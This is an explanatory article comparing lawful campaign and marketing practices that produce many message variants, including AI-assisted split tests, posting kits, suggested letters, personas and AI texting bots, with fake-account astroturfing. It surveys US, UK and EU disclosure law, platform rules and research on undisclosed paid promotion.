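# Legitimate mass political and marketing messages that look like sockpuppetry

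## What do campaigns and agencies write that looks like the work of fake accounts?

Political campaigns, advocacy groups, advertisers and their agencies write many versions of the same message, called message variants, which differ in wording, length, tone or audience. People who run fake accounts do the same. A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by somebody with an interest in the matter. Sockpuppets are one means of astroturfing, the wider practice of making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of many unconnected people. Honest and dishonest writers can both now get variants from an AI model in minutes. The company that runs the model (the provider) receives a request, which is everything the user or the user's software sends to the model, including standing instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. The provider usually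 cannot see what happens to the text afterwards.

Suppose a city is about to vote on a levy to pay for buses and trains, and two customers send a provider identical requests. Each wants 200 comments in favour of the levy, of at most 40 words each, and each in the voice of a different resident, such as a nurse who works nights, a student or a retired driver. They want the comments to vary in tone and vocabulary, with a few that sound grumpy and no two that start the same way.

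The first customer works for the official campaign for the levy. She shows the comments to a survey panel and finds that the nurse's point about getting home after the last train persuades more people than any point about congestion. She prints that point on a leaflet under the campaign's name and leaves nearly all the other comments in a spreadsheet. The second customer owns 200 accounts with invented names and generated photographs. Over a week, he posts one comment from each account under local news stories about the levy.

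Both requests are for many varied first-person texts by invented residents. The deception happens after the model has finished, and the first customer could easily commit it too by printing the nurse's comment as a quotation from a real nurse. Most political consultants distinguish this kind of deception from other uses of AI. In March 2026, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), their US trade body, put hypothetical cases to 213 members. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 80% consider it ethical to use machine learning to test and optimise digital adverts, while 91% consider it unethical to present AI-generated fictional voters as "typical supporters" without disclosing that they are fictional. Even when the advert discloses this, 69% still object.

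### How much campaigns use AI

The same survey found that 57% of the consultants use AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and 83% use it at least weekly. Among Republican consultants, 64% use it daily, compared with 49% of Democratic ones. ChatGPT is the most common tool (74%), followed by Google's Gemini (51%) and Anthropic's Claude (42%). Which provider a campaign uses can depend on house rules. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the Democratic National Committee (DNC) bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini. In the AAPC survey, 61% said their firm pays for individual subscriptions and 33% for enterprise or custom tools, so a good deal of campaign copy probably reaches providers through accounts that look like anybody else's.

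About 39 congressional candidates also reported paying directly for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 cycle, according to Washington Post figures cited in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

The figure for published campaign text is much lower. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) assembled a dataset of 12,977 candidates for US federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and ran a commercial AI-text detector over nearly 30,000 samples from their websites, X accounts and emails. The detector flagged 7.6% of all samples and 3.7% of the emails.

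The two results are closer than they look. The consultants described how they work, and the AAPC interprets their answers to mean that most still use AI for internal tasks. The detector measured only what candidates published before the 2026 midterm campaign, and 85% of the consultants expected to use more AI in that campaign than in 2024. Detectors also miss some AI use, especially when a person has used AI to edit. Among 129 candidates in the dataset who had reported spending on AI tools, the detectors found no AI content for 48%, although many of those tools handle outreach or logistics and don't write anything for publication. Some of the gap may also come from AI-written text that voters never saw, like the text the levy campaign left in its spreadsheet.

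### Split testing and audience segments

In a split test a campaign sends two or more variants of an email to random slices of its list, waits a few hours, and then sends the winner to everybody else. It may vary the subject line, the opening story, the sum it asks for or the sender's name. The size of the list limits how many variants are worth writing, because small differences take large samples to detect. By the usual convention (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), each version needs roughly

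7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

recipients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. If 20% of people open an email with one subject line and 22% with another, that comes to about 6,500 recipients per version. Donations are rarer, and telling a 1% donation rate from a 1.2% rate takes about 43,000. So a campaign with a million addresses, even if it spent the whole list on the test, could try some 150 subject lines but only about 23 appeals for money. With that many comparisons running at once a careful analyst would want still larger groups.

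Campaigns produce hundreds of texts by combining a few choices. They use audience segmentation, which means dividing the public into groups by age, district, past giving or main worry, and write to each group about what it cares about. Eight groups, five arguments, three lengths and two languages make 240 texts in favour of one levy, even before any testing.

Campaigns did all this before generative AI, but it took more staff time. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes AI as the next step in decades of computerised campaigning. It cites a claim by Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group that provides campaigns with digital help, that AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 cycle. Commercial advertisers can see bigger gains. Perloff's *How Meta and Google Benefit From AI-Created Ads* describes how the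 app studio Sociaaal went from 40 adverts a month to 400 after it adopted generative tools, with enough variations to appeal to every type of potential customer.

### Adverts that software puts together

An advertiser on Google's search pages may never write a finished advert. According to Google's *About responsive search ads*, the advertiser supplies up to 15 headlines of at most 30 characters and up to 4 descriptions of at most 90 characters. Google's software selects and orders some of them to make each advert, and learns over time which combinations do best.

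The usual layout has room for three headlines and two descriptions. Since order counts, 15 headlines can fill three places in 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ways, and 4 descriptions can fill two places in 12 ways, which makes 32,760 possible adverts. Google tests only the promising ones, but nobody at the advertiser will have read most of the versions that appear. Google also urges advertisers to supply as many unique headlines as they can, so asking for 15 dissimilar lines that all promote the same thing is an ordinary way to fill in the form.

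An advertiser who needs a disclaimer in every version of an ad has to "pin" it to one of the few positions that always show, because anywhere else it may be left out of some versions. The advertiser does this inside Google Ads, so someone who asked an outside model for 15 headlines could pin a disclaimer later, and the request would not show it.

In the last quarter of 2025, advertisers used Gemini to create nearly 70 million "creative assets" through text customisation in two of Google's automated advertising products, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). An asset is a component of an advert, such as a headline, rather than a finished advert. Over 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Some of these tools suggest variations unprompted. One Meta system uses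 past results to suggest different angles for a message, PPC Land reported, and Meta is extending its automatic translation of voiceovers to at least 11 languages.

Google and Meta are unusual in that they supply the model and also run the advert, so they can see how the text is used. A provider can't see this when its customer copies the text out of a chat window.

### One agency, many voices

An agency writes for many clients, and each wants its own brand voice, the marketing term for a consistent style of writing that belongs to a named organisation or product. In one afternoon, a copywriter might use one account to ask for text in the voices of a chatty supermarket, a sober pension fund and a children's hospital. A single company can need as much range. Alphabet told investors that L'Oréal used one of Google's automated products in 2025 for 800 campaigns across 30 brands and 23 countries.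 AdExchanger reported that advertisers were keen for Meta's AI tools to capture their brand's voice and tone better. Meta now offers a tool that is meant to preserve both when it generates new adverts, and that connects to agencies' own software.

A request to write one offer in 30 voices can be brand work, in which each voice has a company's name attached. Without that context, the request could look like an attempt to disguise one author as 30 people.

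Adverts that imitate ordinary users' posts look more like sockpuppetry. Meta is giving agencies and brands a way to make such adverts as videos with AI avatars and voiceovers, according to EMARKETER's *Meta ramps up genAI powered ad creation as marketers weigh consumer trust* (2026). In one of Sociaaal's AI-made adverts, an invented older woman recommended a dating app in Gen Z slang. A viewer might take her for a real customer, but anyone who notices that it is an advert still knows that somebody is selling something.

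### The candidate's voice by text message

Some campaigns now use AI chatbots that are trained to sound like the candidate and hold text conversations with thousands of voters at once, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the station's reporter that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Vector Political, one of the firms offering this service, had sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Convos, another texting firm, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and was about halfway there by July.

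A campaign gives the model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One user is Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and said the decision to use it was probably the most complicated of his campaign.

A provider sees this traffic as thousands of different texts a day, all favouring one candidate and each adapted to its recipient. Unlike in the other practices, the bot's words go straight to the voter, so its standing instructions may show whether it identifies itself as a bot. Convos, for instance, guides campaigns and their bots to introduce themselves early in the exchange.

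### Words for other people to post

Of all the lawful practices, posting kits and suggested letters look the most like astroturfing, because an organisation writes the text and other people post or send it under their own names. Emails, adverts and campaign texts go out in the name of the organisation behind them.

A posting kit is a set of suggested captions, pictures and hashtags that a company sends to its employees, or to brand ambassadors, who promote a product in return for money or perks. They post from their own accounts. If 300 of them paste in the same caption, the posts look like spam, so whoever prepares the kit wants 300 different captions, all casual and in the first person. One person running 200 fake accounts would want almost exactly the same thing. The kit, however, goes to real people, who can each rewrite their caption or decline to post it.

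Political campaigns use a looser version of this with online creators. Cameron Trimble's consultancy, HUED Collective, is handling at least $600,000 in creator payments for political campaigns this year. Trimble described the method in Digiday's *Why the 2026 midterms could mark a turning point for influencers* (2026). The campaign gives the creator a briefing document and asks whether it fits their views. If it does, Trimble said, "we'd like you to say it in your own words." The DNC's programme for influencers and creators has more than 550 members. Suggesting one post to each of them would mean requesting more messages than the 200 comments on the levy.

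Suggested letters work in a similar way. A supporter enters a name and address on an advocacy group's web page and gets a prewritten letter to the right legislator, which they can edit before sending. The group has a reason to offer many versions, because an office that receives 5,000 identical letters can treat them as one. Specialist software from companies such as Quiller helps campaigns and nonprofits draft customised op-eds, fundraising emails and scripts for volunteers. An op-ed that a group drafts for a local doctor to sign is ghostwriting, a long-established and lawful practice. Such letters and op-eds are legitimate only if the signer knows about the text and agrees to it, and some mass letter campaigns have broken that condition.

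### Invented readers

Marketers write personas, which are descriptions of characters, to keep a particular reader in mind. One might be Denise, a 41-year-old nurse who works nights and no longer relies on the last train. A copywriter can ask a model how Denise would react to a leaflet, or ask it to write a comment on the levy as Denise, and the two requests may produce much the same forty words. A campaign can also use two hundred personas as a cheap mock panel before paying for a real one.

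Inventing first-person comments for a campaign's own use may be the lawful case that is hardest to tell from a fake-account job, because both produce the same kind of text. A campaign that reads the comments to find objections it had not thought of, and then deletes the file, has deceived nobody, and it publishes nothing that could carry a disclosure.

Disclosure here means telling the audience a fact about the speaker, such as who pays, who wrote the message or whether the speaker is real. The use of AI is a separate fact, and campaigns often don't disclose it. In a survey covered by Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, only 12% of campaign professionals said they always disclose it in material for voters. Readers of an AI-written email with the candidate's name at the top can still tell which side it comes from. The table shows where a disclosure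 about the speaker would go in each practice, and the last row shows the fake-account network for comparison. In most rows, somebody adds the disclosure after the model has returned its text.

| Practice | Who writes | Who appears to speak | Who publishes | Where a disclosure would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-tested emails | Campaign or brand staff, with a model | The candidate, campaign or brand | The campaign or brand | Email footer |
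| Messages for audience segments | Staff or an agency, with a model | The campaign or brand | The campaign or brand, often through an advertising platform | Footer, or the sponsor line on the advert |
| Adverts assembled by software | The advertiser writes the parts and the platform combines them | The advertiser | The advertising platform | Sponsor label, or a pinned headline or description |
| Agency work for several brands | The agency, with a model | Each brand, or an invented user in an advert | The brand, or the agency from the brand's account | Account name, advert label or a caption on the video |
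| AI text conversations | A person writes the first text, a model the replies | The candidate or the campaign | The campaign, through a texting firm | First text, or the bot's standing instructions |
| Posting kits and creator briefs | The organiser drafts, the poster may rewrite | The employee, ambassador or creator | The same person, from a personal account | In the post, where the poster has to put it |
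| Suggested letters | The advocacy group drafts, the supporter may edit | The supporter | The letter platform, when the supporter presses send | In the letter, or in a line the platform adds |
| Personas for testing copy | A model | An invented character | Nobody | Nowhere, while the text stays in the office |
| Network of fake accounts | The operator, with a model | Invented independent people | The operator, through those accounts | On every account and post, where the operator leaves it out |

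## What do law and platform rules require a marketer or campaign to disclose?

Suppose the nurse's comment about getting home after the last train appears under a local news story. People use "disclosure" to mean telling readers who paid for the comment, who is really speaking, whether the nurse exists and missed that train, or whether a machine wrote the words. A writer can hide any one of these facts and be open about the rest. A real nurse who takes $50 from the campaign and types her own comment hides only the payment. An unpaid volunteer who invents the nurse and writes the comment without AI hides who is speaking and that the nurse doesn't exist.

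Consumer and election law both focus mainly on payment, but consumer law also focuses on whether the speaker and the experience they describe are real. The rules on AI are newer and patchier. Hardly any of these rules depend on how many messages somebody sends or how much the messages vary, and the exceptions are narrow.

### Paid praise in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on deceptive commercial practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), or Endorsement Guides, explain how it applies that ban to praise for products. The guides are not binding law, so the FTC still has to show that a particular advert was deceptive.

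An endorsement is any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of somebody other than the advertiser, no matter who wrote it. An actor who reads a script calling an exercise machine the best she has ever tried is endorsing the machine, because viewers will think she means it. Two unnamed shoppers who discuss detergent in an obviously fictional scene are not endorsing anything. A marketer can therefore fill an advert with invented people as long as the audience can see that they are invented, which it usually can't in a comment thread.

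The Guides require disclosure of a material connection between endorser and seller, such as pay or employment, if the audience would not expect it and would consider it when judging the endorsement. Free products, family relationships and the chance of a prize can also count. The test is whether a significant minority of the audience is unaware of the connection, so the need for disclosure depends on the setting. People who see a doctor in a television advert expect that the company paid her. If the company pays the same doctor to post on social media, readers may take the post for independent advice, so it needs a disclosure.

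The disclosure also has to be hard to miss. A line on an influencer's profile page is not enough, and neither is one that readers see only after they click "more". If an advertiser aims a foreign-language advert at people who can't read English, the disclosure must be in their language. It must also be as clear on a phone as on a computer. A retailer with 240 versions of an advert must meet these requirements in every version.

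Endorsers, advertisers and agencies can all be liable. Endorsers must give their honest opinion and disclose their ties to the advertiser. Advertisers should tell endorsers what to disclose, check that they do so and act when they don't. An agency may be liable if it publishes adverts without the necessary disclosures, or if it hires and directs endorsers who leave them out. Careful supervision lowers an advertiser's risk of an enforcement case, but the FTC does not treat it as a safe harbour.

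Under the Guides, an advertiser may reword a customer's praise, including with an AI model, provided that the new version doesn't distort the customer's opinion or appear in quotation marks as her exact words. The advertiser can lawfully run 30 differently worded adverts based on one happy customer's praise, but can't present her as 30 customers.

The number of paid reviews matters in one part of the Guides. If a company pays people for honest reviews, and those reviews materially raise the product's average star rating, a disclosure in each review may not be enough. The company would probably also need a disclosure for people who see only the average.

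### Reviewers who do not exist

The FTC also has a binding rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR Part 465, which took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC's template *Warning Letter* (2025) lists a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Mondaq (2025) reported that the commission sent such letters to ten companies in December 2025, the same month it set aside an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr.

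The rule bans businesses from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience of it was. Disclosing a payment would not cure the violation. A business that buys reviews or circulates testimonials is liable for fakes it knew or should have known about. The rule also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative.

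Other provisions require officers and managers who review their own business to disclose their position. A business that knew or should have known that a testimonial came from an employee may not circulate it without disclosing the tie, unless the audience can already tell.

One fake review is enough to break the rule. The number of fake reviews affects the size of the penalty. If a court counted each one as a violation, the penalty for 200 could be about $10.6 million.

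One FTC case closely resembles the 200 accounts in the bus levy example. The FTC's July 2026 complaint in *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC* concerns a company that trades as TruHeight and sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. The FTC alleges that TruHeight bought about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles, which posted ChatGPT-written comments on the company's own pages. The FTC charged this conduct under section 5 alone, and used Part 465 for reviews that employees wrote on TruHeight's website and for discounts the company gave in return for five-star reviews.

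Timing may explain the split, since the emails about the profiles date from 2023. A "consumer review" under the rule must also appear on a site or platform that is at least partly for reviews, and a Facebook comment might not qualify. If a company did the same today, the FTC could argue that a comment describing a customer's experience is a testimonial from somebody who doesn't exist. It could also use the rule's ban on buying fake signs of social media influence, because those signs include comments from accounts that belong to no real person. The settlement the FTC announced in April 2026 included a $4 million judgment, partly suspended because TruHeight and its owners couldn't pay it all.

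Several other cases followed in 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a complaint in May against Premium Home Service, a home repair business that allegedly employed no technicians. Its owner, employees and their relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews and illustrated them with misappropriated pictures of real people. In October the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The firm allegedly paid people to write reviews, including rideshare drivers who photographed its paperwork in different places to make it look as if it had worked there.

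The same month, the FTC brought a case under section 5 alone against GovAssist, a passport service that allegedly posed as part of the government. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) notes that the complaint does not identify who wrote or bought the fake reviews, and that the rule's provisions on fake reviews apply only to people who wrote, created, bought or sold them. A regulator that has found fake reviews may therefore still need to find out where they came from before it can use the stronger rule.

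In each of these cases the reviews supported a larger alleged deception about the product or the business, so the cases are weaker evidence of how the FTC would treat a company with a sound product that merely forgot to tell its staff to disclose their jobs. The nearest case is probably Publishing.com, which sold courses on earning money from self-published books. According to EIN Presswire's *FTC Approves Final Order Against Publishing.com, Settling Allegations It Misled Consumers*, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to disclose that reviews were written by employees and by relatives of its executives, but the main allegation was about exaggerated earnings.

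Part 465 applies mostly to people and entities that sell products or services, and the Endorsement Guides apply to praise for products, companies and industries. Neither was written to cover a bus levy campaign that invents a nurse, since such a campaign has no product to sell.

### Posing as a customer in Britain and the EU

Schedule 20 of Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lists commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a practice changed anybody's decision. The list includes falsely posing as a consumer when acting as a trader. It also includes submitting or commissioning a fake review, defined as one that is presented as based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. A review by a real customer is also unlawful if it conceals that somebody commissioned it.

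The Act defines "writing" a review as creating it by any means, which would include asking an AI model to write one. It also bans offering traders a service for submitting or "facilitating" fake reviews. An agency that sold reviews by invented customers would itself break the law, whatever its client did with them.

The bans on fake and undisclosed paid reviews took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces them, can decide cases without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* announced five investigations in March 2026. One concerns whether Dignity, which runs 46 crematoria, asked its staff to write positive reviews, and another whether Pasta Evangelists gave customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. The CMA had reached no conclusion in either case by October. That month,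 its head of consumer protection warned in *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) that a business could break the law just by asking staff to review its products.

The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has a similar list. The ban on falsely presenting oneself as a consumer dates from 2005. Since May 2022 the list has also included submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, or commissioning someone else to do so. Like the British rules, these bans don't cover attempts to influence how people vote.

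### Who paid for a political message

In US federal elections, a candidate's committee has to put its name on its adverts in the familiar "paid for by" notice. An outside group has to do the same and also state that no candidate authorised the message. For groups that aren't political committees, the duty generally covers adverts that expressly urge people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, or that ask for contributions. Online, it covers messages that somebody pays to place on another person's site or app, and a political committee's own website.

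A committee's emails need the disclaimer once it sends more than 500 "substantially similar" ones. Few disclosure rules depend on both how many messages are sent and how much they vary. For paper mailings, the Federal Election Commission treats letters as substantially similar even if they differ in the recipient's name, occupation or location. A model could rewrite every email much more thoroughly than that, and it is not obvious how the threshold would then apply. A campaign can avoid the question by putting the disclaimer in every email's footer.

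The federal rules leave a larger gap for posts that a campaign doesn't pay a platform to place. A committee that used 200 fake accounts to publish such posts in a congressional race might not have to include a federal disclaimer on any of them. The rules also have a gap for influencers whom campaigns pay to post on their own accounts. The federal rules don't cover the bus levy because it is a local ballot measure, so state and city law would determine what the campaign's leaflet must include.

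EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, is broader. It covers paid messages, in-house work and political advertising campaigns that aim to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. Each advert needs a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, identifies the vote or law in question, and links to a fuller notice. The regulation exempts opinions people express in a personal capacity. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply, which gives campaigns there more reason to rely on posts by supporters.

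### When a machine wrote it

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

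The exception probably covers most campaign copy. A staff member who reads the nurse's comment before it goes on a leaflet under the campaign's name meets its requirements. The man with 200 accounts may also read every comment before he posts it, but he would have trouble claiming editorial responsibility for words he attributes to other people, although Article 50 doesn't expressly require him to tell readers who holds that responsibility. Either way, an AI label would not tell readers that one man wrote all 200 comments.

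Article 50 separately requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. This would cover a bot that answers voters' texts in a candidate's voice. Since 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot on public websites and apps to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

California's newer laws are mostly about pictures and sound. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) summarises SB 1050, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 16 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under this law, adverts for products or services that prominently feature a synthetic performer must disclose that the performer is synthetic. A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure or voice that appears human and is not meant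 to depict any identifiable person. The disclosure must be close to the performer and last long enough for a reasonable viewer to notice and understand it.

The older woman who recommended a dating app in Sociaaal's advert would need such a label in California from January. A viewer who reads the label knows she isn't real, so the advert is probably closer to the FTC's fictional shoppers than to a fake testimonial. SB 1050 would probably not apply if she appeared only as a name above a written comment, since it seems to be aimed at performers people can see or hear. The state's AI Transparency Act also leaves out text, requiring providers to embed hidden information about origin only in images, video and audio.

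### What the platforms count as inauthentic

Platforms' rules change often and use different terms, but they mainly concern who controls an account. Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour covers people who use accounts, pages or groups to mislead others about who is behind them, where their content comes from or how popular it is. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for organised efforts, centred on fake accounts, to manipulate public debate. Supporters who post a campaign's message from their own real accounts don't fit that description, even if there are thousands of them. Meta may still act against a network of real people who organise to break its other rules, such as those on harassment.

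TikTok uses the term "covert influence operations" for networks of accounts that work together to mislead people or its systems while trying to sway public discussion. That definition doesn't cover open organising. But TikTok requires users to turn on a disclosure setting when they promote a product, and it bans creators from taking money for political posts. A creator hired by a political campaign could therefore comply with US election law and still break TikTok's rules.

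X has long permitted people to coordinate for or against a cause and to run several accounts with distinct purposes. It forbids fake accounts and artificial amplification, such as paying people to inflate a post's engagement, even when each person uses only one account. It may also reduce the reach of posts that repeat the same text.

YouTube has no close equivalent to Meta's definition. It bans fake engagement, impersonation and spam, and Google reports removing channels that it links to "coordinated influence operations". Supporters can upload videos for the same cause, but creators have to declare paid promotion. In YouTube's rules on earning money, "inauthentic content" means mass-produced or repetitive videos, so a channel can lose its advertising income even if everybody knows who runs it.

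The volume of messages therefore matters more to platforms than to lawmakers, mainly because platforms have rules against spam. A spam filter may hide ambassadors' identical captions even though each ambassador is a real person who has disclosed their tie to the sponsor.

| Rules | What the audience must be told, or what nobody may fake | Where the number of messages matters |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Endorsement Guides | Unexpected ties such as pay or a job; the opinion must be genuine | When paid reviews raise an average star rating |
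| 16 CFR Part 465 | That a reviewer is an insider; reviewer and experience must be real | In the total penalty |
| UK and EU consumer law | That a seller is speaking; the experience in a review must be real | Not in the bans themselves |
| US federal disclaimers | Who paid, and whether a candidate authorised the message | In a committee's emails, above 500 similar ones |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Who sponsored the advert and who controls the sponsor | Nowhere |
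| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That AI generated a text on public matters, unless the exception for human review applies | Nowhere |
| California SB 1050 | That a performer in an advert is synthetic | Nowhere |
| Platform rules | Commercial ties; nobody may fake who runs an account | In rules on spam and repetition |

### An employee posts the company's praise

Priya works in the warehouse of a company that makes cargo bikes. Its marketing team asks an AI model for 50 captions and sends one to each of 50 employees. Priya's caption is about doing the school run in the rain and arriving with two dry children. She owns the bike, and it did rain that day. She posts the caption from her personal account without mentioning her job.

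Under the Endorsement Guides, Priya's post is an endorsement because readers will think the experience is hers, and her job is a material connection. In a similar case in the Guides, an employee of a robot manufacturer praises its new product on a discussion board. The FTC expects such an employee to disclose the job, and expects an employer that directed the posts to monitor them. Priya could meet the requirement by starting her caption with "I work for them", but not by only naming her employer on her profile page. The marketing team could have written that disclosure into all 50 captions.

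Part 465 places more of the responsibility on the company. By sending out the captions, it caused an employee's testimonial to spread without a disclosure, and it knew she worked there. The rule's disclosure duty for insiders covers officers and managers, so it doesn't apply to a warehouse worker, although she could still be liable under section 5. If the company asked her to post the same words on a review site, the manager who asked would risk liability unless he had told her to disclose her job. He would also have to act if he learned that she hadn't.

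If Priya had never ridden the bike, adding "I work for them" would not be enough, because the school run in her testimonial would be invented. The company would be responsible for a testimonial that misrepresents her experience, which Part 465 forbids.

In Britain, Priya's post without the disclosure could count as a trader posing as a consumer, because she is speaking on the company's behalf. It might also count as an undisclosed commissioned review. British law defines a review as anything relevant to a buying decision, wherever it appears, and treats any kind of incentive as commissioning. The EU also bans traders from posing as consumers, so the post could be illegal there too. If she has never ridden the bike, the post is probably a fake review under both British and EU law.

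The use of AI changes very little here. Priya is not a synthetic performer, and a caption about a bike is unlikely to count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. Her Meta account is genuine, so the post is not coordinated inauthentic behaviour even if 49 colleagues also post. On TikTok, she would probably need to turn on the disclosure setting for commercial content.

The outcome changes if the company asks her to post against the bus levy, perhaps because it hopes to sell more bikes. The levy isn't a product, so US rules on endorsements and reviews don't apply, and neither do federal election disclaimers. State and local law determines whether she or the company has to disclose anything. In an EU country, if the levy went to a referendum, a company that wrote and organised such posts could well be producing political advertising, and would then have to put its name on them.

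## How often do paid ambassadors and influencers say that they are paid?

Priya could have disclosed her material connection to the company in four words. Most of the paid promotion that researchers have measured online also lacks a clear disclosure, and in American politics many paid creators have no legal duty to provide one. A missing disclosure therefore does little to distinguish a network of fake accounts from an honest campaign.

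### Sponsored posts on Twitter

There is no public list of the posts that brands have paid for, so researchers have to infer hidden sponsorship from other evidence. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, did this with over 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021. Each post mentioned one of 268 brands that had more than 500,000 followers and at least 10 sponsored posts in 2021. They counted a post as disclosed if it had a label such as #ad or #sponsored, and 773,393 posts did. They then estimated how many of the other 100.7 million were also paid promotion.

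They trained a classifier (software that sorts texts by their wording) to tell sponsored posts from ordinary ones. The labelled posts served as examples of sponsored language. The examples of ordinary language were unlabelled posts that contained common phrases such as "laugh out loud" and no typical advertising phrases such as "use code". On posts not used in training, the classifier recognised 89.2% of the sponsored ones and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the ordinary ones.

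It then flagged 24% of the remaining unlabelled posts. Some of those must be false alarms, so the researchers corrected for the known error rates. If s is the true share of sponsored posts, then

0.892s + 0.082(1 − s) = 0.24

and s comes to just under 20%. That makes about 19 million hidden sponsored posts, so 96% of all sponsored posts were undisclosed.

The estimate assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same outside the test, which may not be true. For example, an unpaid fan's post sharing a discount code can sound a lot like an advert. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary posts, the same calculation would give an undisclosed share of about 88%, falling to about 65% if it wrongly flagged 23%. Ershov and colleagues also trained a version that was biased towards finding too few hidden adverts, and the estimated share was still 82%. They call this a lower bound, but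 it assumes that hidden adverts sound no more commercial than labelled ones, which they can't test directly.

For the average brand, the undisclosed share of sponsored posts fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, although the FTC issued clearer guidance during those years. Readers can't easily spot sponsored posts without labels. When the researchers showed Twitter users sponsored posts with the labels removed, 34% failed to recognise them as sponsored. In early 2023, Twitter closed the research access that the study used, which makes the study hard to repeat for X.

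### Commission links on YouTube

Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, studied affiliate links, which earn a creator a commission when a viewer buys something through them. The link itself is therefore evidence of a financial tie. Their software followed the links in 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024 and found affiliate links in about 147,000 of the videos. Of the roughly 140,000 English-language videos with affiliate links, 46% had some written disclosure, and only 12% clearly met the FTC's standard as the researchers understood it.

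To meet that standard, a disclosure had to say plainly that the creator earned money and identify the links it meant. "Support me by clicking below" was too vague about the money. The words "affiliate link" alone failed because they didn't explain that anyone gets paid.

The study counted only written disclosures, which left out creators who told viewers about the commission only on camera, so the true share with some disclosure is probably above 46%. Most of the videos came from links posted on Reddit and may not be typical of YouTube.

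The share of videos with clearly compliant disclosures rose from 5.5% in 2015–2018 to 14.5% in 2018–2024. Inexperience doesn't explain the low rates very well, because channels with over a million subscribers complied less often (10.8%) than those with under 100,000 (14.8%). In the news and politics category, only 3.6% of videos with affiliate links clearly complied.

Compliance was much higher when YouTube added the disclosure automatically. Its shopping feature adds the words "Earns commission", and 62% of the videos from that programme clearly met the standard, compared with 13% of a baseline group in 2024. Creators who join the programme may differ from those who don't, but the gap suggests that many creators would accept a label if they didn't have to write it.

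Earlier studies also found low disclosure rates, although they measured different things. According to Ershov and colleagues' review, researchers found no disclosure in 93% of YouTube videos and 95% of Pinterest posts with affiliate links in 2018. Among German Instagram influencers, who faced stricter rules, the undisclosed share was 40% to 60%. The European Commission checked 576 influencers and found that 20% systematically disclosed their advertising, a stricter standard than labelling a single post.

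### Why federal election rules leave influencers out

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) deliberately exempted influencers who post on their own accounts when it extended its "paid for by" rules to more online advertising in 2023. The rules cover payments for space on somebody else's site or app, and a creator pays nobody for space on her own account.

*How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) explains that the FEC reasoned that a paid creator is an individual expressing herself, so her post isn't advertising. Weber wants the exemption closed, as did two Democratic commissioners who dissented at the time. They pointed out that influencers must tell their audience when a company pays them to endorse toothpaste, and argued that influencers should also have to do so when they are paid to endorse a candidate.

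Campaign finance reports provide only some of the missing information. Political action committees have to report what they spend on influencers, but they don't have to name the influencers if they pay through an agency. Some organisations also require secrecy. Weber describes a Democratic-aligned programme called Chorus, which offered influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that forbade them to reveal the arrangement. He considers this entirely legal.

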